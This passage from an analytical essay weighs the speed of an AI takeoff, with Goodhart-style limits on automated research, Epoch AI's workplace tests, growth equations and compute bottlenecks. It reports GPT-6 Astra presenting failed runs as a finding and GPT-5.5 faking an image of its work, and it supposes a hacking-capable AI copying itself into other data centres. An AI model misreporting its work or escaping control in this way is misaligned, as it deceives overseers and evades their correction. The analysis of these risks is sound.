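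Reed also does not think simulation can fill the gap, partly because automated researchers would struggle to tell whether a new model had improved. On SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself against flawed tests could score higher and higher without becoming much more useful outside the laboratory.

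Reed also borrows an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that customers reveal what they want by choosing, so nobody has data on how they would respond to a new product until somebody offers it. Even an extremely intelligent simulator would lack this data before then.

A system might instead leave the laboratory knowing little about a field and learn on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop a good method for this, because they would need to compare methods on a wide range of real problems. Reed admits that some of this is guesswork and invites readers to give it less weight because it may be wishful thinking.

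### Fields with a built-in test

Mathematical answers can be checked without customers using them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with the company's AI, Claude. A draft in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long, according to *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026), which was too long for a human referee to read. But the proof was also available in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it passed this check on other mathematicians' computers within hours.

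Reed's argument allows for this, because an AI can practise with a proof checker and get reliable answers. It can try a step, learn that it fails and try again millions of times without leaving the data centre. The checker can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, but people decided long ago that the famous open problems are.

Hacking offers similar feedback, because an attack either works or fails. Stewart describes a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

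Games give a more mixed result. Reed observes that Claude writes compellingly about the card game Dominion but is not great at playing it. Slay the Spire, another card game, requires long chains of decisions, and within six months the leading models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. The models had probably read a great deal about the game, which is nearly ten years old, so the testers tried its sequel, which came out in 2026. Stewart reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95 percent for top human players. This counts a little against Reed, because the model evidently carried over some skill to a less familiar game, but it was still far behind experienced players.

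Success in one checkable field doesn't guarantee success in another, either. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most office work can't be checked by software the way a proof can. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, notes that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. To examine this gap, Epoch AI gave leading models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help, and the researchers graded the results by hand.

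*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65 percent of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. A score of 100 would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. At 65, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, so Hong and colleagues count the task as failed.

One of those mistakes is especially relevant to automated research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have recognised that the setup was at fault. An automated laboratory that made this mistake could use a lot of computing power pursuing the false finding.

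*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

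That preference supports Reed more directly than the low scores do. If automated researchers can't recognise better work, they can't rely on their own judgement to train better successors. The Center for AI Safety met a related problem in the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects well enough for a paying client. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. The centre built an automated judge, but its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that human judges are still necessary.

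Still, the scores are rising quickly. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Fable's score rose from 65 to about 82 percent between reports less than six weeks apart. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent originally completed 2.5 percent of projects, and Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* quotes the centre as saying the rate is "rapidly increasing".

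Reed could reply that Anthropic learned from its many customers, which is the contact with the world that the argument requires. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. Epoch's test is also small and covers one research organisation with its own tastes. But Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, likewise finds that the model often matches a human expert but falls well short of one in important parts of many tasks.

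### What the objections imply for the response window

In his slides on the essay, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". If so, governments would have decades to respond to most harms. They could watch each use of AI and correct mistakes as they appeared, much as they did with cars and medicines. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, this view implies that new laws against catastrophic harm from advanced AI would be premature, because they would aim at the wrong targets. AI Futures Project objects that even a crisis decades away can require early work, and gives antibiotic resistance as an example.

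If Reed is right, the window would vary by field. A company would have to use its models in medicine, manufacturing or warfare before the models could become superhuman in those fields, and outsiders would probably notice. Hospitals, manufacturers and ministries would also gain bargaining power, because they hold records of real work. Reed therefore thinks policymakers' growing attention to internal deployment may be misplaced.

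Narayanan recommends promoting diffusion. But if Reed is right, diffusion also gives AI the practice it needs to become superintelligent, so a government that wanted more time might have reason to slow diffusion in some fields.

Reed gives no estimate of how long this practice would take. It could take less time than adoption by the whole economy, since a few cooperative firms in each field might provide enough of it. Reed also suggests that AI companies may enter industries themselves, one after another. AI companies already have contact with the outside world, because their models answer customers' questions all day.

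Even if AI spreads slowly, a dangerous system could also emerge inside one company, because slow diffusion does not delay internal deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks come mostly from deployment fits a tool that does nothing until a customer uses it. The claim fits much less well for an agent with access to its developer's code, chips and network, because the developer has already deployed it where it could do damage. They expect auditing and monitoring to control such risks, but for this agent both would have to start before public release.

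A system also does not need to be superhuman at everything to be dangerous. Suppose one were far better than any person at AI research, mathematics and hacking, but no better than present models at running a business or winning an election. It would fall short of superintelligence, but it might still break into other data centres and run copies of itself there before any hospital had bought it. The weaknesses Reed describes could help people stop it, since it would be poor at predicting how they would react. But people would have to notice the threat first, and adoption surveys would not help them detect it.

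## How AI that does AI research could speed itself up

An AI that was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at most other things might not stay mediocre at them, because its research could produce better AI. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as a loop in which AI systems enlarge a company's research workforce and the larger workforce builds better systems.

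Bostrom's formula could not show whether each round of self-improvement would be faster than the last, because nobody had a unit for intelligence. More recent models use how much research a company can do with the same chips, which is easier to measure.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company runs 100,000 automated researchers, and they find a way to run twice as many on the same chips. The company then has 200,000 researchers, but they may take longer to find the next doubling than the original 100,000 took to find the first.

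Ideas get harder to find because researchers use up the easy ones first, an effect economists call "fishing out". Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work, so 200,000 of them do less than twice as much as 100,000. This is called the "stepping on toes" effect.

Suppose the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers get through work 1.52 times as fast. The next doubling then takes 1.41/1.52 times as long as the last, or about 7 percent less time. If it took 1.68 times as much work, it would take 11 percent longer, and progress would slow even though the workforce had doubled.

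### The condition for acceleration

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe technology in general. Without a constant that only sets the time scale, it is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-b}L^{a}$$

$S$ is the level of software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research. $L$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $a$ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of research if $a$ were 1, and makes it $2^{0.6} = 1.52$ times as fast if $a$ is 0.6. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, with each doubling of software taking $2^b$ times as much work as the one before.

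Once AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, labour is proportional to software. Putting $S$ in place of $L$ and dividing by $S$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{a-b}$$

The growth rate rises as software improves if $a$ is larger than $b$, and falls if $a$ is smaller. The usual measure is the ratio $r = a/b$, called the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1.

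Each doubling takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the one before. The table applies this to three cases in which $a$ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months.

| | b = 0.75 (r = 0.8) | b = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | b = 0.3 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 11% longer | 7% shorter | 19% shorter |
| Software after 6 months | 3.7 times better | 4.2 times | 4.8 times |
| Software after 12 months | 11 times better | 23 times | About 100 times |
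| 1,000 times better | Month 50 | Month 22 | Month 14 |
| 1,000,000 times better | Month 192 | Month 34 | Month 15.7 |
| Doublings pile up near | Never | Month 45 | Month 16 |

The last row comes from adding up the doubling times. With $r = 1.2$ they are 3 months, 2.8, 2.6 and so on, and an endless series of this kind has a finite total:

$$\frac{3}{1-2^{-0.1}} \approx 45\ \text{months}$$

In the equation, software doubles infinitely many times before month 45. With $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

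The three cases look very similar for the first half-year, so even an official with accurate monthly figures from inside the company, which no government has, could easily mistake one for another. But later, going from a thousandfold improvement to a millionfold one takes almost 12 years with $r = 0.8$, 11 months with $r = 1.2$, and less than eight weeks with $r = 2$.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this kind of model describes an explosion in efficiency or labour, not in intelligence. The company gets more and more researchers, but the equation has no separate term for researchers who have ideas that no number of the old ones would have had. Ord considers such models something of a lower bound, because an AI could also choose to work on making its successors smarter.

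### Why the curve never reaches infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real system would reach infinity. The equation reaches infinity on a particular date, so some factor it leaves out must change the course of growth by then.

Growth could eventually slow because a given set of chips can only do so much, however good the software. No program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, for example. As software nears this ceiling, improvements become much harder to find, $r$ falls below 1, and the curve flattens into an S. The equation could still be a good guide before then. If the ceiling is a millionfold improvement away, software in the case with $r = 2$ gets most of the way there in under 16 months.

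Ord puts more weight on the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes. Infinitely many doublings can fit before a fixed date only if they become arbitrarily short. With $r = 2$, the fourteenth doubling would take about six days. If finding an improvement, testing it and putting the new system to work takes at least a week, and each turn yields one doubling, the doublings stop getting shorter after the thirteenth, when software is about 8,000 times better. Software would then double once a week, which is extremely fast but still finite. Training a leading model now takes months, so the real minimum may be much longer than a week.

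The outcome also depends on the equation's exact form. Ord gives an example in which the rate of improvement is proportional to $S\log S$ instead of a power of $S$. Software then eventually outgrows any exponential but stays finite at every date. Nobody knows whether AI research follows one formula or the other, and a few early doublings would not show which.

### Estimating r from human research

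Nobody can yet observe a company whose researchers are all AI, so estimates of $r$ come from the history of human research. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every 24 months and software efficiency doubles every 17 months, $r$ is about 1.4.

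Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in 2025 to argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. They relied heavily on estimates by researchers at Epoch AI, as did Davidson and Houlden's follow-up for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that software was chosen because it is arguably the closest available stand-in for the research that would matter.

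The best data are on computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises images. Epoch compared the number of researchers in the field with training efficiency, which rises as less computing power is needed to train a model to a given standard. Each time the number of researchers doubled, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times.

That figure would be comfortably above 1 if automated AI research were just like human research on computer vision. Davidson and Houlden think automated research would differ in at least five ways, and they adjust the figure for each.

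| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
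| Returns get worse as software advances before full automation | 1.2 |

The final figure is much less reliable than the 1.4 it started from. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden doubled $r$ based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. They chose 2, although they trust the experiments more. With 1.7 and no other changes, the final figure would have been about 1.0, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. With 2.5, it would have been about 1.5.

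They allow for this with a range for $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60 percent that $r$ starts above 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the evidence hints at increasing returns but finds it highly uncertain. The post criticizes both the weak data and the equation, which economists designed for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce by hundreds or thousands within a few years, and nobody has observed research under those conditions. The post recommends targeted experiments, which seems right to me, because another careful reanalysis of computer vision would not reduce the main uncertainty.

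### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Even with a good estimate of $r$, a forecast requires knowing how fast the loop runs at the start and how much improvement is possible before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden therefore ran many simulations, drawing four inputs at random from the ranges below.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over all AI research | 2 | 8 | 32 |
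| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (a in the equation above) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each of Davidson and Houlden's simulations begins when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, but in their simple economic model it makes progress only about 15 times faster. The faster thinking multiplies the pace of progress by about 5.5, and the larger number of researchers multiplies it by another 2.8. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median speed-up of only 8 times because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

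Estimating how much more efficient software could become before reaching its limits involves more guesswork. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. That suggests software could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as well as a person, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They expect further gains of between 10,000-fold and ten-billion-fold beyond that, because people spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to their jobs, often from poorly presented material, and with brains whose size is limited by the skull. They admit that gains this large would far exceed anything in the historical record.

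Their median for $a$ is 0.3, instead of the 0.6 in the worked cases, because experiment compute stays fixed and accounts for half of the research input. While $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, $a$ affects how sharply. With $r = 1.2$ and $a = 0.3$, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Even this acceleration is brief, because in the simulations $r$ falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling. A run that starts at $r = 1.2$ drops below 1 after a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

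| Total AI progress, at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. For software alone to produce three years of total progress in one year, it would therefore have to make six years' worth of software progress in that year. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Any growth in computing power would add further progress.

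The feedback loop has little effect on the one-year results. If AI made software progress six times faster on the first day and progress never accelerated again, the company would still fit three years of progress into one. Fitting in ten years would require a constant speed-up of 20. In the range that Davidson and Houlden use, the chance that the initial speed-up is at least 6 is about 60 percent, and the chance that it is at least 20 is about 17 percent. The simulation gives almost the same chances of fitting three and ten years of progress into one. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down seem to roughly cancel out.

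The loop matters most in short bursts, as the four-month column shows, and these bursts also leave a government the least time. A constant speed-up would have to be at least 18 to produce three years of progress in four months. The chance of a speed-up that large is about 21 percent, but 41 percent of the runs made that much progress. Ten years of progress in four months would need a constant speed-up of 60, which is far outside the range, yet it happened in 12 percent of the runs.

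In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, but that variant also used more aggressive inputs. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster than today and might be more than ten times faster. They don't expect it to be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works. They report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt an explosion would improve software even more than tenfold.

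They also call their model a "glorified" back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, thought they should have stressed this much more and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The worry is fair because the simulation's results follow from its inputs, and the most important inputs are educated guesses. Running the simulation more times would not improve those guesses.

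### The forecast behind AI 2027

For the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method in *Takeoff Forecast*. They listed four milestones and guessed how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next, with no AI help and no additional chips. Then they estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each stage.

| Milestone | Time humans alone would need to reach the next one | Speed-up of software research from AI | Median date |
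|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The first step shows how the method works. At five times the human speed, four years of work would take almost ten months, and at 25 times it would take about two. The speed-up rises from one value to the other along the way, and the simulation gives a median of about four months. (It also includes a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder can already do everything a superhuman researcher can.)

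A superhuman coder would speed up research only fivefold, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to make coding about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about one year, but the later rows are extremely uncertain. For the step from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, the 80 percent range for human researchers working without AI help is 2.4 years to a million years. The 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

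In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates in the AI 2027 scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. The scenario was therefore never quite a median forecast, though most of the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

### The AI Futures Model and its updates

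In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model*. It simulates the whole path from present systems to superintelligence and, unlike the other two forecasts, allows for growth in a company's computing power along the way. It treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once coding takes little time and effort, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, but AI with better taste can get more out of each experiment.

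The group therefore asks whether improvements in taste could accelerate progress on their own. The answer depends on how long it takes to double the speed of research, compared with the previous doubling. In the equation used earlier, this ratio depends only on $r$:

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling of research speed}}{\text{time for the last one}} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

AI Futures Project calculates that the AI 2027 forecast used an $r$ of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so each doubling took 0.64 to 0.78 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste improves.

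By the formula, a ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an $r$ of about 2, and a ratio of 1.2 to an $r$ of about 0.8. The three forecasts therefore roughly match the three worked cases. AI 2027 resembles the case in which doublings cluster near month 16, Davidson and Houlden's median resembles the one that takes until month 45, and the AI Futures Model, on taste alone, resembles the one that never takes off. The match is inexact because the forecasts start at different speeds and the AI Futures Model also includes growing computing power.

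Most of the difference between the group's two models comes from how the forecasters estimated the strength of the loop. For AI 2027, they worked out $r$ from their own guess of how long humans would need to get from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. For the new model, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various past measures and assumed that research taste would improve similarly. This gave slower improvement in taste, which was enough to change the median case from acceleration to slowdown.

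That median is very uncertain. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations that use Lifland's inputs, and 17 percent of the simulations are at least as fast as AI 2027. Growing computing power also speeds up the slower cases. With the same inputs, the model gives a 26 percent chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding, and 43 percent within three years. Lifland raises these to 30 and 60 percent, mostly because he expects AI to speed up chip research and production too, which the model leaves out.

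The December model also moved the start of the takeoff about three to five years later. The forecasters attributed roughly two years of this delay to a smaller effect from AI assistance before coding is fully automated. Part of that came from correcting an error in the AI 2027 timelines model, which had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The forecasters had forgotten that ideas get harder to find. They had also left out experiment compute, and including it added about another year.

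Part of the delay disappeared within a few months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. At this milestone, a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Both men had been extrapolating from measurements of how long a coding task can be before AI usually fails at it, made by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They now estimated that this length was doubling about every four months, instead of the five and a half they had assumed earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one. If the length keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the milestone about six months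 closer.

Later in 2026 the forecasters added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's median inputs, programmers already work twice as fast with AI, the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The gain would therefore grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed in about 21 months. The forecasters also began to simulate the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, and they judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

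The forecast start of the takeoff moved several years later. It then moved part of the way back, mainly because of new measurements of coding. Those measurements are much weaker evidence about what happens after humans stop contributing. In December 2025, Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and he expected hardly any evidence about takeoff speed within the following year. He thought disagreements about how to model a takeoff mattered more at that stage than better estimates of the inputs.

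## Limits from computing power, training time and parallel work

Those forecasts also depend on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. An automated researcher still has to train a model to test a promising idea, and that takes computing power. A company can copy the researcher in minutes, but the copies would share the same chips, so adding a million more might only make each one wait longer to run experiments.

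Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input (here, labour) can replace another (experiment compute). Davidson and Houlden's simulation set it to 1, a convenient middle value. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out experiment compute but acknowledges that a shortage of it could hold back AI progress.

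### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

The usual formula is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is the pace of research, $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The elasticity is $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the exponent in the formula. At $\rho = 0$ the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{KL}$, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

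Suppose labour rises 100-fold and experiment compute stays the same. Under Cobb–Douglas, research goes $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as fast. If the elasticity is two thirds, so that $\rho$ is −0.5, the result is

$$\left[\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100^{-0.5}\right]^{-2} = 0.55^{-2} \approx 3.3$$

Adding researchers shrinks the second term towards zero, which leaves $0.5^{-2} = 4$, so progress could be at most four times as fast, however many researchers were added.

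| Elasticity | Exponent ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If the inputs are complements, the pace of research has a ceiling. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so once the pace stops rising, each improvement takes longer than the one before.

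Researchers at Epoch AI once argued that a software intelligence explosion could end before software became even ten times more efficient. They relied on an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calculates that this elasticity would limit software progress to about six times its present speed. But an estimate from manufacturing is a poor guide to an AI company.

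### An estimate from AI companies' own spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure the elasticity at leading AI companies and worked out what an explosion requires at each value. In the growth equation used for the feedback loop, $a$ measures how much extra researchers help and $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when $a$ is larger than $b$, as before. If it is 1 and the weights are equal, half of $a$ has to be larger than $b$. If it is below 1, $b$ has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

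The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is based on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the cost of computing, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. An elasticity of 2.6 means that a 1 percent rise in relative wages leads to about 2.6 percent more research compute per employee.

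Whitfill and Wu ran this calculation in two ways. The first used raw computing power and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second counted near-frontier experiments, those about as large as the company's biggest training runs, and gave −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

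The same spending can suggest that computing power can replace researchers or that it can't, depending on how the computing input is measured. Suppose that over some years a company's computing becomes ten times cheaper, wages barely change, and its largest training runs grow 100-fold, while compute rises from half of its research budget to three quarters. If the input is raw computing power, the company spent a larger share of its budget on something that became cheaper, as firms do when they can swap one input for another. But a near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much, because it uses about 100 times as much compute. Counting experiments as the input therefore means that the company spent a larger share on something that became more expensive, as firms do when they can't manage without it.

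| Data used | Elasticity with raw computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, which is true of the experiments column. But the other column makes the finding that labour can replace compute look rather fragile. One estimate there is 0.89, when the finding requires a value above 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too uncertain to rule out 1.

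The experiments version depends on how much computing companies used for research, which nobody outside them knows. Whitfill and Wu therefore took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data, and they admit this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the real ratio changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the calculation, so this version's very close statistical fit is no reason to trust it.

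Adding the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. This favours the version that includes it. Both versions assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of people and chips for its research. A company that stockpiled chips for future customers, or hired as fast as it could train new staff, would break that assumption.

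### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson's most direct reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because experiments use it. If software becomes ten times more efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the worked case with an elasticity of two thirds, 100 times the labour makes research 3.3 times as fast. With ten times the experiments as well, research goes 23 times as fast.

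A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better software doesn't let a company run more of them if it also uses the software to train more ambitious models. Davidson responds in Forethought's note that researchers might learn enough from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the objection implies software progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, but software progress didn't slow down.

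People who train large models are less sure that results from small experiments hold at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Davidson also thinks some of the speed limits implied by economists' estimates are too low. The estimates he was told of would cap software progress at between two and 100 times its present pace. He finds a cap below ten implausible and doubts any below 30, partly because AI researchers told him that with unlimited thinking time they could design much better experiments, stop failing runs early and optimise every part of the system. He therefore puts $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0. He grants that a sceptic could accept a low cap, and nobody has an experiment that would prove the sceptic wrong.

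Some of his other points are reasons to distrust the economic estimates, which could overstate or understate the limits on progress. Like the growth equation, the CES formula is untested at anything near the scale of an explosion, because the estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two.

The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. But it might still have to test new ways of working, and some of those tests would need chips.

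Finally, the estimates use a formula that treats all labour as identical, so they don't account for better researchers wasting fewer experiments. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

Davidson expects compute to have little effect early in an explosion and possibly a large one later. Even the early effect may be larger than he expects. With $\rho$ at −0.2, the bottom of his range, 1,000 times the labour makes research about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times under Cobb–Douglas. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. Effective compute counts a gain in software efficiency as if it were extra chips.

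### Waiting for the next model to train

A company also has to train an improved model before that model can do research, and training a leading model takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay in two ways, with quite different results.

The first is a short calculation. Suppose software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To match that pace, the company must also halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one more software doubling to train an equally good model with half as much computing. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

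The second is a simple simulation that begins when AI takes over all AI research and software suddenly starts improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows the time until software in the simulation improves without limit, a point that real software would never reach.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
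|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With 100-day training runs, retraining makes the explosion about three times as long, and the explosion takes less than ten months only under very extreme assumptions. The short calculation gives a much smaller delay because it assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. Training time is therefore a bigger obstacle to a sudden takeoff than to one that builds over several years. This helps governments, since a sudden takeoff would give them the least notice.

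A company can avoid some of this delay by improving finished models or making them cheaper to run. It can also use a model before its training ends, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. But Forethought assumes that a company can use all its chips productively for shorter and shorter training runs, and warns that the delay could be much longer if it can't.

### Dividing the work among more agents

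Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. This limit would apply even with plenty of chips.

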